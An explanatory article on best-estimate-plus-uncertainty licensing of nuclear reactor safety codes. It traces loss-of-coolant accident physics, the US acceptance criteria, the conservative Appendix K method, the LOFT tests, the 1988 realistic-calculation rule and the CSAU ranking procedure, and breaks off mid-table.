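# Best-estimate-plus-uncertainty licensing of nuclear reactor safety codes

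## How a reactor's emergency cooling is judged by calculation

Best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU) is a method for showing by calculation that a nuclear reactor would survive an accident without serious fuel damage. An analyst simulates the accident as realistically as present knowledge allows, quantifies the uncertainty in the result, and compares the unfavourable end of the uncertainty range with a safety limit. In an older method, the conservative or bounding calculation, the analyst deliberately picks models and inputs that make the predicted outcome worse than the real one would be. Glaeser (2010), in *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment*, counted about seven countries that used BEPU in licensing, including the United States.

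This work centres on the loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), in which a break in the reactor's cooling circuit lets water escape faster than the normal supply replaces it. Every plant has an emergency core cooling system (ECCS) of pumps, tanks and valves to put water back into the core. Regulators judge whether that system is good enough largely from computer calculations.

### A large break, from blowdown to reflood

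In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, the cooling water reaches about 320 °C but stays liquid because the circuit holds it at about 15.5 megapascals, roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. Pumps drive the water through pipes called cold legs into the reactor vessel. There it flows down a ring-shaped gap inside the vessel wall (the downcomer), into the space under the core (the lower plenum), and up between the fuel rods. Pipes called hot legs then carry it to the steam generators, which remove its heat. Each fuel rod is a thin tube of zirconium alloy, the cladding, filled with uranium oxide pellets. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the cladding is near 300 °C in normal operation, while the centre of a pellet can be as hot as 2,000 °C.

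The most severe case in the US rules is a double-ended rupture of the largest pipe, in which the pipe breaks completely and water pours from both ends. *Large Break LOCA Analysis/Result* (Todreas, 2006) gives the usual assumptions. The break is in a cold leg, the worst place for this type of reactor, and the plant loses outside electricity at the same moment. The control rods do not need to work, because the chain reaction depends on the water and stops when the water leaves the core.

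The first stage is blowdown, the emptying of the circuit. Thermopedia, a reference work on heat transfer, describes this stage for a modern plant with about 250 tonnes of coolant. Within a second the pressure falls to about 11 megapascals, where the hottest water begins to boil, and after some 25 seconds it has dropped to the pressure of the surrounding building. About 70% of the coolant would still be liquid at that point, enough to cover the core if it stayed in the circuit. In the worst case, however, water flashes to steam throughout the circuit and the steam sweeps most of the liquid out through the break.

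The fuel dries out within a second and the cladding heats up, at first from heat that was already in the pellets. With no water to carry that heat away, the temperature evens out across the rod in a few seconds. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the pellet's centre cools at about 100 °C per second and the cladding warms about as fast. Decay heat, which the radioactive products of fission keep releasing after the chain reaction stops, then becomes the main heat source. It is enough to warm uncooled cladding by a few tens of degrees per second. The zirconium in the cladding also reacts with steam when very hot, releasing heat and hydrogen.

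Decay heat alone would raise the cladding above 1,200 °C before blowdown ended, but the escaping coolant prevents this. The pumps in the unbroken loops keep turning for a while by inertia and push some water back into the bottom of the core. Later, some liquid drains back from the steam generators. These flows remove about half of the heat even in the hottest regions, which stay dry throughout.

Refill begins while blowdown is still under way. When the pressure drops below about 4 megapascals, large pressurized tanks (accumulators) automatically discharge water into the cold legs. The escaping steam carries some of this water around the downcomer and out of the break before it can reach the core, an effect called downcomer bypass. After blowdown ends, the lower plenum takes about ten seconds to fill, while the core continues to heat up.

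Reflood starts when water reaches the bottom of the rods. A quench front, the line at which water first wets the hot metal, climbs each rod and produces steam and droplets that cool the rod above it. The highest temperatures occur near the top of the core, where they keep rising until the front comes close. But the steam has to escape through the steam generators, and the pressure it builds up holds back the incoming water, an effect called steam binding. According to Thermopedia, a quarter of the core is under water after a further 10 to 20 seconds, the accumulators run empty, and pumps then raise the level by a few centimetres per second. The core is fully wet 150 to 300 seconds after the break, which is too soon for operators to have helped.

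### The five acceptance criteria

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (section 50.46 of Title 10, or 10 CFR 50.46) sets five conditions that the calculated accident must meet:

1. The peak cladding temperature (PCT), the highest temperature that the cladding reaches anywhere, must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). This limits embrittlement of the metal and keeps it away from temperatures at which the reaction with steam could sustain itself.
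2. Oxidation must nowhere consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness. Heavily oxidised cladding can shatter when cold water reaches it.
3. The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. Hydrogen can burn or explode inside the reactor building.
4. The core must keep a shape that water can cool. Hot cladding softens and the gas inside blows it outward; as Imperial College London's *The reflood process* explains, the swollen rods narrow the passages between them and divert water to neighbouring channels.
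5. After the initial success, the ECCS must hold the core at an "acceptably low" temperature for as long as the long-lived radioactivity requires. Otherwise the fuel could heat up again later, for instance if debris clogged the sump from which the pumps draw their water.

Only the first three have numerical limits, and the 17% limit is an indirect measure of whether the tube will hold. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *LOCA Criteria Basis and Test Methodology* (2011) explains that the tube's strength lies in the metal beneath the brittle surface oxide, and that the tube fails when too much oxygen has diffused into that metal. Regulators in 1973 lacked a good way to calculate how the oxygen was distributed, so they used total oxidation, which is easy to calculate, instead. The 17% figure came from tests in which researchers crushed rings of oxidised tube and noted when the rings cracked instead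 of deforming. In later impact tests at Argonne National Laboratory, 17% was adequate only if the peak temperature stayed at or below 1,204 °C, so the figure also depends on the temperature limit.

Of the five criteria, the PCT gets most of the analysts' attention. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988), which demonstrated a realistic method for the NRC, quantified the uncertainty of the PCT alone. It justified this choice on the condition that the PCT, including its uncertainty, stayed below the temperatures at which oxidation and hydrogen production begin.

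### What a system code computes

Engineers cannot stage the full accident at a working plant because the test would wreck the reactor and might release radioactivity. It would also cover only one break in one plant, whereas the regulation requires calculations for a range of break sizes and locations. Operating history does not supply the data either. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) found no documented double-ended break from any of the mechanisms it reviewed, which is reassuring about the pipes but leaves no real accident of this kind to check the calculation against.

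The nearest thing to a full test took place at LOFT, a small reactor that the US government built in Idaho for the purpose. An NRC report on one LOFT experiment gives its power as 36.7 megawatts, about a hundredth of the heat output of a large commercial core. According to the NRC's summary of the large-break series, cladding temperatures stayed well below the licensing limit, and researchers saw for the first time that the cladding quenched, or cooled sharply, during blowdown. This quench removed a large part of the fuel's stored energy. These results still have to carry over to a full-size plant.

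A system code does the carrying over. This is a program that computes flow, pressure and heat throughout the cooling circuit, one small time step after another. Its core is bookkeeping: mass, momentum and energy that leave one part of the circuit must turn up in another. For a short length of cladding at temperature T, the energy account looks roughly like this:

C · dT/dt = q_pellet + q_reaction − h · A · (T − T_coolant)

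Here C is the heat capacity of the metal, q_pellet the heat arriving from the fuel, q_reaction the heat of the reaction with steam, and A the surface area in contact with the coolant. The form of the equation follows from physics, but the code has to take the value of h, the heat-transfer coefficient, from a formula fitted to experiments. That value can change by a factor of a hundred or more between a surface under boiling water and one in dry steam.

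Such a formula is called a closure relation because without it the code has more unknowns than equations. A code needs many closure relations. An important one gives the critical flow at the break, which is the greatest rate at which a mixture of steam and water can leave an opening, however low the pressure outside. This rate determines how fast the circuit empties. A closure relation is only as reliable as the experiments behind it, and during blowdown a plant may pass through conditions that no experiment covered.

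The analyst must also divide the plant into cells on which the code solves its equations, a step known as nodalization. Smaller cells capture local hot spots and flow patterns that larger ones average out, but they take more computing time. No single division is correct, and the choice affects the results. International Standard Problems are exercises in which several teams calculate the same experiment or reactor event. Glaeser notes that in every one, users of the same code got different results because they had chosen different cells and code options. For this reason, the regulator approves the whole calculation procedure, which the Code of Federal Regulations calls the evaluation model. It includes the codes, assumptions, parameter values and treatment of inputs and outputs.

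Checking a code involves verification and validation. Verification establishes that the code solves its equations correctly, for example by running a problem with a known exact answer. Validation uses experiments to establish that the equations describe the plant well enough for the purpose. A fully verified code will still calculate the wrong temperature if its heat-transfer formula is poor. Agreement with an experiment can also mislead, because errors may cancel. A code that overestimates both how much water escapes and how well the remaining water cools could match a test but be wrong about the plant. According to Glaeser, the NRC raised this concern when Siemens sought approval for a method that derived uncertainty from the differences between calculated and measured results.

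In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would let operators make some changes to their calculation methods without NRC review if they adopt an acceptable program of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The NRC's chairman hopes to put a final version before the Commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

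### Margin to the limit, and margin to damage

"Safety margin" can mean the distance from the calculated result to the regulatory limit, or from that limit to actual damage. The table illustrates the first meaning on a temperature scale, using three hypothetical results.

| Cladding temperature | What lies there | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| about 300 °C | Normal operation | NRC |
| 760 °C | Best estimate of the peak | Invented |
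| 960 °C | Upper bound of the best estimate | Invented |
| 1,150 °C | Conservative result | Invented |
| 1,204 °C | Regulatory limit | 10 CFR 50.46 |

The 390-degree gap between the best estimate and the conservative result is similar to one found in practice. Boyack and colleagues describe an early study in which analysts removed five pessimistic assumptions one at a time from a conservative calculation, and the peak temperature during reflood fell by about that much. The upper bound represents a 95/95 bound, which means there is at least 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes do not exceed it.

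In BEPU, the margin is the distance from the upper bound to the limit, here 244 degrees. The best estimate is 444 degrees below the limit, but 200 of those degrees reflect uncertainty in the calculation and do not count as margin. The conservative calculation for the same imaginary plant gives a margin of 54 degrees. The plant is equally safe in both cases, but an operator who can show a margin of 244 degrees has room to request permission to run at higher power, and Glaeser reports that many US utilities did so.

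A calculation accepted as conservative can still fall below the 95/95 bound. Glaeser describes a large-break calculation for a German reactor of 1,300 megawatts electric that used realistic models with pessimistic inputs, a combination several countries accept as conservative. Its highest temperature was above the peak of the 95/95 bound, but at other times in the accident the calculated temperature fell below the bound because the pessimistic inputs did not make up for all the uncertainty in the models.

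The margin between the limit and damage depends on the metal, so a plant calculation cannot enlarge it. Sources disagree about the size of the temperature margin. Thermopedia places runaway oxidation just above 1,200 °C. According to Imperial College London's *Loss of coolant accident (LOCA) phenomena*, heat from the steam reaction exceeds decay heat only at 1,450–1,500 °C, and the reaction may become self-sustaining at 1,550–1,650 °C, which would leave a margin of about 250 degrees or more.

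Whether the 17% oxidation limit leaves a safety margin depends on what counts as damage. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports quench tests on fresh cladding in which rods that were free to shrink broke only at 38–40% oxidation and fully restrained rods at about 20%, both above the limit. In Argonne's ring tests, cladding from long-used fuel, which had absorbed a good deal of hydrogen in service, turned brittle at 8–9%, or at 5% if water quenched it from 800 °C. These low figures come from a newer oxidation formula that gives about 13% where the old one gives 18% for the same exposure, so the shortfall is smaller than it appears, but it remains. In Japanese quench tests, similarly long-used cladding fractured above Japan's limit of 15%.

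The two sets of results are compatible, because a brittle tube may still survive if nothing strikes or pulls it hard enough to break it. US regulators based their limit on ductility, the ability to deform before cracking, so they did not have to estimate the forces on a rod during the accident. By that standard, the 17% limit leaves no margin for some long-used cladding. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed to replace it with limits that follow the measured transition from ductile to brittle, but the rule text of July 2026 still has 17%.

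An applicant in the United States may use a realistic evaluation model to show that it meets the five criteria, provided that it compares the model with experiments, estimates the uncertainty, and shows a high probability that the results stay within the limits. NRC guidance sets that probability at 95% or more. The applicant may instead follow Appendix K, the part of the regulations that prescribes the features of a conservative calculation. *Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US* dates Appendix K to 1974. The NRC began allowing the realistic option in 1988.

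## Conservative calculation under Appendix K, and why the rule was changed

### From the Semiscale tests to the 1974 rule

Appendix K goes back to experiments in Idaho in the winter of 1970–71. Researchers opened a simulated break in Semiscale, a small, electrically heated model of a reactor's cooling circuit, and then injected emergency water. Most of the water left through the break, and almost none reached the core. The result cast doubt on the assumption that emergency water would reach a reactor's core. It did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant, because Semiscale had only one loop and was much smaller.

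The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued interim criteria in June 1971 and then held public hearings on them. Reactor manufacturers defended their calculations against outside critics and some experts from the government's own laboratories. The final rule took effect in January 1974. eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, the current text, still cites Westinghouse's testimony of October 26, 1972, from those hearings as the source of an acceptable boiling formula.

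### The main required features

Most of the important features of Appendix K stand in for something that engineers in 1974 could not calculate with confidence.

The analyst must set the heat from decaying fission products at 1.2 times the values in a 1971 draft standard from the American Nuclear Society. Those values assume that the reactor has been running indefinitely, so that the fission products have built up to their maximum. The extra 20% covers the uncertainty in the decay data of the time and makes the cladding hotter for most of a large-break calculation. The calculation also starts with the reactor at 2% above its licensed power, to allow for instrument error. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let operators reduce this allowance, and the current text requires them to show that the lower figure still covers the error.

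For the reaction between zirconium and steam, the analyst must use the Baker-Just equation of 1962, the older and more pessimistic of the two oxidation formulas compared earlier, and assume that the reaction never runs short of steam. If a rod bursts, the calculation must include oxidation inside the tube for at least 1.5 inches (4 cm) on either side of the opening. Measurements at the highest temperatures were scarce in 1974, and nobody could say how much steam would reach a given patch of metal. These assumptions all add heat and oxide, and the added heat makes the metal react faster.

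Once the escaping fluid is a mixture of steam and water, the analyst calculates the flow through the break with the Moody model of 1965, which gives a theoretical maximum. The real flow depends on details of the break that nobody can know in advance, so the analyst applies a discharge coefficient to the break area and repeats the calculation for at least three values of the coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0. A larger flow empties the circuit sooner, which usually raises the calculated temperature.

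The rule's treatment of injected water most clearly reflects the Semiscale result. For a cold-leg break in a pressurized water reactor, the analyst must subtract all the emergency water injected during downcomer bypass. Researchers did not yet know what fraction would reach the lower plenum, so the rule assumes that none does. As a result, the calculation has the lower plenum filling later and the core heating up for longer.

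Appendix K also restricts rewetting, the return of liquid water to a hot surface. When a surface passes the critical heat flux, steam forms so fast that the liquid loses contact with the metal. Once the code predicts this at some point on a rod, the analyst may not assume a return to ordinary (nucleate) boiling there for the rest of blowdown, even if the calculated conditions would justify it. In 1974 there were no good data on when hot cladding in a depressurizing reactor would get wet again. Boiling water removes heat far better than steam does, so the ban keeps more stored energy in the fuel in the calculation and makes the core hotter when refill begins. Later, if water rises through the core at less than one inch per second, the analyst may count only on cooling by steam.

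Other parts of Appendix K are much less pessimistic. Friction in the pipes may follow realistic formulas, and formulas for heat transfer once the critical heat flux is exceeded need only give values at or below the average of the measurements. The rule therefore sets no overall degree of conservatism, which depends on how the separate features combine in a particular plant.

### The case for bounding

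The logic of a bounding calculation is simple. Let T(x₁, …, xₙ) be the peak cladding temperature as a function of the uncertain inputs. Suppose that T rises with every input, and that the analyst knows an upper limit bᵢ for each one. Then, whatever the true values are,

T(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ T(b₁, …, bₙ)

An Appendix K calculation doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each value is, or whether two errors tend to occur together. A reviewer can check that decay heat is multiplied by 1.2 and that the injected water is left out. This kind of review can be quick. According to a letter in the NRC's files, by late 1974 the committee of outside experts that advises on reactor safety already believed that all four US reactor manufacturers had models that would conform to Appendix K after some changes by the regulator's staff.

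The margin between the calculated and real temperatures also leaves room for unknown effects and undetected errors. Appendix K itself contained such an error. Its original text accepted the Dougall-Rohsenow formula for the cooling of fuel rods covered by a film of steam. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (1988), later research showed that this formula overestimates cooling under some conditions and so can underestimate the fuel's temperature. The NRC let operators who were already using the formula in approved models continue, because comparisons with its own realistic codes showed that the models as a whole were still very conservative.

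This episode only partly supports bounding. Pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the models did compensate for the error, but the NRC could tell they were sufficient only because it had realistic calculations for comparison. Under the permission, if later changes lowered a model's calculated peak temperature by 50 °F (28 °C) or more, the operator also had to stop using the formula wherever it overestimated the cooling. Otherwise an operator could have removed the assumptions that compensated for the error and used the lower calculated temperature to justify raising the reactor's power.

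### Why pessimistic inputs can give an optimistic result

The inequality above fails if T decreases as some input increases over part of its range. This happens in a loss-of-coolant accident, and several provisions of Appendix K exist because of it.

One of them concerns the break flow. A larger flow empties the circuit faster, but it also changes how much water the core receives, and the highest cladding temperature may occur at a smaller flow. If the results suggest that the highest temperature occurs at a discharge coefficient below 0.6, the analyst has to keep lowering the coefficient until the maximum is found. Similarly, the analyst must assume that the pump impellers are locked during reflood if that gives the highest temperature, and otherwise that they turn freely.

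Sometimes the pessimistic assumption is that safety equipment works. When calculating how well the core cools during reflood, the analyst must assume a low pressure in the reactor building, with every installed pressure-reducing system operating. Steam is less dense at low pressure, so it has to move faster through the steam generators to carry the same mass, and this holds back the incoming water more strongly. An engineer checking whether the building will withstand the accident needs to assume high pressure instead, so no single set of inputs is pessimistic for the whole plant.

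Even extra decay heat can lower the calculated temperature. In a small break, the core may be only partly under water, and steam bubbles raise the level of the boiling mixture. More heat produces more bubbles, so the mixture may cover parts of the rods that would otherwise be dry. The extra heat also boils the water away sooner, and which effect is larger depends on the timing. A decay heat multiplier of 1.2 that is conservative for a large break may therefore not be conservative throughout a small one.

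Glaeser reported a German calculation in which pessimistic inputs failed to bound the outcome, because the result fell below the 95/95 bound for part of the accident. An analyst who looked only at the peak would have missed this.

Searching for the worst value, as Appendix K requires for the break flow, is practical for one or two inputs but not for many inputs that interact. Ten inputs with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and the worst case may not be among them.

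### How stacked assumptions mislead designers and operators

*Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance*, a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, says of Appendix K that a model built to give an upper bound is inherently unsuitable for showing what would actually happen in an accident. The paper adds that nobody had quantified how conservative the licensing model was.

An Appendix K calculation does not count water that has entered the vessel, and it assumes that metal that might get wet stays dry. These unrealistic assumptions affect the timing of all later events in the calculation. They do little harm when the calculation is used only to check that the peak cladding temperature stays below 1,204 °C, but they matter more when it is used to write instructions for operators, who need to know what they will see and how long they have to act.

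Small breaks made this problem pressing. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began as a small loss of coolant, and afterwards the NRC wanted the industry to make its small-break models more realistic. Regulatory Guide 1.157, the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), explains that the risk from small breaks depends mostly on whether operators recognise the event and whether the equipment is available, and much less on errors in the calculation. The guide also states that Appendix K diverted NRC and industry resources to analyses with assumptions "known to be nonphysical".

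The stacked assumptions also affected the plants. Boyack and colleagues list those with a significant effect on the design and operation of pressurized water reactors: the rules on stored energy, decay heat, discarded water, rewetting, pumps and reflood. To keep the calculated temperature below the limit, operators had to restrict the power of the hottest fuel, which made it harder to concentrate power in the middle of the core, away from the vessel wall. Over the years neutrons make the steel of that wall brittle, and a brittle vessel could crack if cold water suddenly hit it while it was under pressure. Restricting the power of the hottest fuel could therefore increase the risk from this kind of accident, known as pressurized thermal shock.

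The NRC also noted in the Federal Register that lower calculated temperatures might allow emergency diesel generators more time to start. It acknowledged that operators might also use the lower temperatures to justify installing fewer or smaller emergency pumps, which would reduce a plant's actual ability to cool its core. The NRC expected the net effect on safety to vary from plant to plant.

### What LOFT and other research found

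After 1974 the NRC and others carried out a large research programme, which the NRC summarised in the *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis*. Some of the evidence on the size of the conservatism came from calculation. In the early study that found a reduction of about 390 degrees in the reflood peak, analysts made five changes in turn. They first removed the pessimistic treatment of the steam reaction, then that of decay heat, then the discarding of injected water. The fourth and fifth changes concerned liquid that separates from the steam above the core and can fall back into it. The five changes hardly affected the earlier peak during blowdown. The study does not give each assumption a fixed share of the total reduction because the effects interact. For example, a core with less decay heat also oxidises less.

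Tests in the LOFT reactor in Idaho showed what the calculations were missing during blowdown. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) describes two tests that simulated a complete break of a cold leg. The pumps kept running in both tests, which differed mainly in reactor power.

| | Test L2-2 | Test L2-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 24.9 MW | 36.7 MW |
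| Peak cladding temperature | 516 °C | 641 °C |
| Time of the peak | 5.8 s | 4.95 s |
| Rewetting across the core | 8.0 s | 8.5 s |
| First emergency injection | 12 s | 14 s |
| Core full of water again | 55 s | 55 s |

The peak temperatures were 688 and 563 degrees below the licensing limit. In both tests the core got wet again several seconds before any emergency water entered the circuit. At first, relatively cool water escaped through the broken cold leg at a high rate. After three or four seconds, hot water from the core reached the break and began to boil there, which sharply reduced the flow. The pumps then pushed more water towards the vessel than the break could discharge, and the surplus went down the downcomer and up through the core. Appendix K forbids analysts to count on this rewetting during blowdown.

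RELAP4, the code used for the forecast, had not predicted the rewetting. Leach and Linebarger describe how analysts tried to find out why. Correcting the starting conditions and trying a different heat-transfer formula did not help. The code predicted rewetting only after they cut the calculated break flow by about 15% and changed the point at which the code switches from its formula for cool water to its formula for boiling water. These changes barely affected the early pressure but substantially altered the flow through the core. The adjusted model matched the flows in L2-3 very well but still failed to predict the rewetting, and Leach and Linebarger concluded that the heat-transfer models needed more work.

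The thermocouples on the outside of the cladding were another possible source of error, because they act as small cooling fins and might have caused the sudden cooling themselves. Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989), in *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*, report that separate experiments and further analysis confirmed that the rewetting was real. However, the thermocouples did lower the first temperature peak by delaying when the surface dried out, so the measured peaks make the margin look somewhat larger than it was.

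Rewetting also depended on the pumps. According to Modro and colleagues, it would occur unless the pumps lost power at the moment of the break and were also disconnected from their flywheels, which normally keep them turning. The experimenters created these conditions in two tests. In one, L2-5, the cladding reached 805 °C, about 400 degrees below the limit, so the margin did not depend entirely on early rewetting.

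The LOFT results also bear on the worry that began with Semiscale. Modro and colleagues found that only a small part of the emergency water escaped through the downcomer, whereas Appendix K requires calculations to treat all the water injected during the bypass period as lost. The emergency cooling was effective even when the experimenters deliberately weakened it. But the path water takes through a downcomer depends on the downcomer's size, and LOFT was small, so regulators still wanted full-scale tests.

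Leach and Linebarger also ran a calculation for a large commercial reactor and found that the early rewetting was likely there. They concluded that licensing calculations were "more conservative than previously thought". Their measurements support this conclusion better than the large-reactor calculation does, because that calculation used the same code that had missed the rewetting in L2-3. Ten years later, Modro and colleagues found that newer codes calculated the flows in LOFT fairly well but still calculated the sudden cooling poorly. So the research showed that Appendix K was very pessimistic before anyone had a fully reliable realistic calculation to replace it.

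### SECY-83-472 and the choice of a new rule

The NRC first relaxed its practice without changing the regulation. Manufacturers had built more pessimism into their models than Appendix K required, and SECY-83-472, a staff paper of November 17, 1983, addressed this excess. According to the NRC, a company could use a statistical analysis of uncertainty to justify relaxing the additional pessimism, as long as its model kept the features required by law. The paper accepted an approach that estimated the 95th percentile of the result, the value that the result has a 95% chance of not exceeding. In 1985, still under the old rule, the NRC approved a method based on General Electric's realistic codes for boiling water reactors.

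An NRC paper on the permanent rule change compared several options. One would have allowed realistic models but lowered the limits of 2,200 °F and 17% oxidation to leave room for error, giving every plant the same allowance regardless of the quality of its analysis. Another kept the limits and required the applicant to evaluate the uncertainty of the calculation. The NRC chose this option so that an applicant with better data could show a larger margin.

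The NRC published the proposed rule change in March 1987. One commenter called it illegal because its only purpose was to save money, and saw nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should be reduced when the uncertainty is reduced. It argued that keeping them unnecessarily large took resources away from other safety improvements. It described the safety benefits of the change as substantial but hard to quantify.

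The benefits to operators were easier to count. The NRC estimated savings of several million dollars a year in fuel and operating costs at some plants, and more at plants that could raise their power. It also considered a large break so improbable that the choice between the two methods would have little effect on public risk. On that view, the change posed little danger, but a more accurate large-break calculation would not by itself make the public much safer either. The stronger safety arguments were indirect, such as less damage to the vessel wall and better use of engineers' time.

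Another objection was technical: apart from General Electric's work, the methods for estimating uncertainty were new and untried. Two groups of reviewers, including the NRC's own advisory committee, generally favoured the method the NRC was developing, but they pointed out that nobody had yet applied it to small breaks or to the reflood stage of a large break. Some doubted that this would succeed. The NRC went ahead anyway, reasoning that applicants did not have to use its method and that the agency needed it mainly to check their work.

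### What the 1988 rule requires

The final rule appeared on September 16, 1988 and took effect a month later. An applicant who chooses the realistic route has to do the following:

1. Calculate enough breaks, of different sizes, locations and other properties, to give assurance that the most severe ones are among them.
2. Justify the claim that the method realistically describes how the reactor would behave.
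3. Compare the method with applicable experimental data.
4. Identify and assess the uncertainties in the method and its inputs, so as to estimate the uncertainty of the result.
5. Take that uncertainty into account when comparing the result with the five acceptance criteria, so that there is "a high level of probability" that the plant would meet them.

The regulation does not specify a percentage or a statistical method. Commissioner Asselstine had asked whether it should also require an explicit degree of conservatism. The NRC decided against this because the uncertainty allowance already served that purpose and adding more would defeat the aim of a realistic calculation. Appendix K remained available indefinitely as an alternative, as 17 of the 21 commenters on that question had wanted.

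The rule also set reporting requirements for changes to approved models and errors found in them. At least once a year, operators following either route must report every change or error that affects the calculated temperature. If the effect on the peak temperature exceeds 50 °F, they must report it within 30 days. Operators add up the sizes of smaller errors regardless of direction, so errors of +40 °F and −40 °F count as 80 °F even though they leave the calculated temperature unchanged. The NRC wanted to hear about such cases because two large errors that cancel still cast doubt on the model.

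### Regulatory Guide 1.157

The May 1989 guide describes methods that the NRC staff would accept, though an applicant may propose others. Its central instruction is that a model should predict the mean of the experimental data rather than a bound on them, which reverses the approach of Appendix K. An analyst who leaves out a physical process should normally include its possible effect in the uncertainty rather than add a deliberate bias. The analyst may model rewetting during blowdown if the calculated conditions justify it, and need not assume that a pump has locked unless the calculation predicts it.

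A best-estimate calculation may still contain several conservative assumptions. The NRC accepts a conservative model where a better one would hardly change the result, or where the analyst can establish only an upper limit for some effect. Analysts may also set inputs such as the initial power or the opening time of a valve to unfavourable values instead of varying them. The result must still be realistic enough to show the important processes, and a reviewer must check whether each conservative assumption actually raises the calculated temperature.

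The guide sets the required probability at 95%, mainly because the NRC already used that figure elsewhere in reactor analysis. If the analyst can justify a normal distribution for the peak temperature, the guide takes the upper limit as the mean plus two standard deviations. For a mean of 800 °C and a standard deviation of 60 °C, this gives 920 °C. The exact 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, or about 899 °C. The extra 21 °C allows for possible error in the assumed distribution. This approach requires no separate statement of confidence, unlike the 95/95 bound that later became common.

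## Setting up a best-estimate analysis: scenario, phenomena and code

The NRC and its contractors developed a procedure called code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU) to show that applicants could meet the 1988 rule's requirement for an uncertainty estimate. Boyack and colleagues presented it in October 1988 with a demonstration on a large cold-leg break, and the full report followed in December 1989. In *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology*, a presentation of the fuel manufacturer Framatome's licensing method, Carlson (2003) notes that the group that wrote CSAU included nobody from industry, although two of its members worked for a private firm, S. Levy, Inc.

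According to NRC records, reviewers at the Idaho laboratory also used CSAU as an auditing tool, checking Westinghouse's realistic large-break method against it as well as against the rule and Regulatory Guide 1.157.

### The fourteen steps

CSAU has three elements. The first establishes what a code must be able to do to simulate the accident and whether it can do it. The second compares the code with experiments, which include separate-effects tests, which examine one process in isolation, and integral tests, which use a scaled model of the whole cooling system. The third determines how the remaining errors affect the results calculated for the plant. In the table, a bias is an error that tends in one direction.

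| Element | Step | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and code capabilities | 1 | Specify the accident scenario |
| | 2 | Choose the plant |
| | 3 | Identify and rank the physical processes |
| | 4 | Select a frozen version of the code |
| | 5 | Assemble the code's documentation |
| | 6 | Decide whether the code is applicable |
| Assessment and ranging of parameters | 7 | Choose the experiments for comparison |
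| | 8 | Divide the plant into cells |
| | 9 | Determine the accuracy of code and experiments |
| | 10 | Determine the effect of scale |
| Sensitivity and uncertainty analysis | 11 | Determine the effect of the reactor's inputs and initial state |
| | 12 | Run sensitivity calculations for the plant |
| | 13 | Combine the biases and uncertainties |
| | 14 | State the total uncertainty |

The procedure fixes the order of the work and leaves many details open. In step 13, for instance, the analyst may combine the uncertainties in several ways but has to justify the choice.

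### Choosing the scenario and the plant

An uncertainty estimate applies only to one kind of accident in one kind of plant, because different processes govern different accidents. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), written for the agency's reviewers, describes two extremes. When a coolant pump stops but the water stays liquid, the outcome may depend on little more than friction, heat transfer and the pump's inertia, and operating plants may supply enough full-scale data to check the calculation. A large break involves complex processes over a wide range of conditions, and checking the calculation requires extensive testing.

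Analysts historically used separate codes for large and small breaks because different phenomena were important in each, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Westinghouse has since developed a realistic method that covers every break size. When one code is used for several classes of accident, the NRC still expects a separate description of each class and its dominant phenomena.

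The plant matters because the key processes can depend on its design. Boyack and colleagues chose a Westinghouse reactor with four coolant loops and fuel assemblies of 17 by 17 rods. Framatome's later method covers Westinghouse plants with three or four loops and a Combustion Engineering design with two hot legs and four cold legs.

### How a ranking table is made

A large break involves so many processes that quantifying the uncertainty of every one would take too much work, and many hardly affect the result. Step 3 therefore produces a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT), in which experts rank the physical processes that matter most in a given accident.

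The panel first chooses a figure of merit, the quantity by which it judges the importance of each phenomenon. In the demonstration this was the PCT. A panel that chose oxidation instead might rank the phenomena differently, since oxidation depends on how long the metal stays hot as well as how hot it gets. The panel also divides the accident into phases, here blowdown, refill and reflood, because a process that dominates one phase may hardly matter in the next. Boyack and colleagues then went through the plant component by component, from the fuel rods to the break, and listed more than forty phenomena.

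The simplest way to rank such a list is a vote, in which each member rates every phenomenon high, medium or low and the panel discusses the differences. Boyack and colleagues combined expert opinion with the Analytical Hierarchical Process, a technique that builds a ranking from comparisons of two items at a time. Suppose, to invent an example, that a panel considers break flow three times as important as pump behaviour and six times as important as steam binding, and pump behaviour twice as important as steam binding. The technique looks for weights w such that

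wᵢ / wⱼ = aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the panel's judgement of how much more important item i is than item j. Weights of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11 satisfy all three judgements. If the judgements conflict, the technique finds weights that fit them as well as possible and measures the inconsistency. It cannot detect judgements that agree with one another and are wrong.

Forty phenomena would require 780 pairwise comparisons for each phase, so panels usually group them, for example by plant component, and compare the groups first.

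Six phenomena came out on top for the large break. Boyack and colleagues matched each of them with the quantities in the code that represent it:

| Highly ranked phenomenon | Phase | Matching quantities in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Break flow | Not tied to one phase | Mass flow |
| Stored energy and fuel response | Not tied to one phase | Heat transfer across the gap between pellet and cladding, fuel conductivity, power peaking, surface heat transfer and five others |
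| Flow of steam and water through the pumps | Not tied to one phase | Mass flow, pressure |
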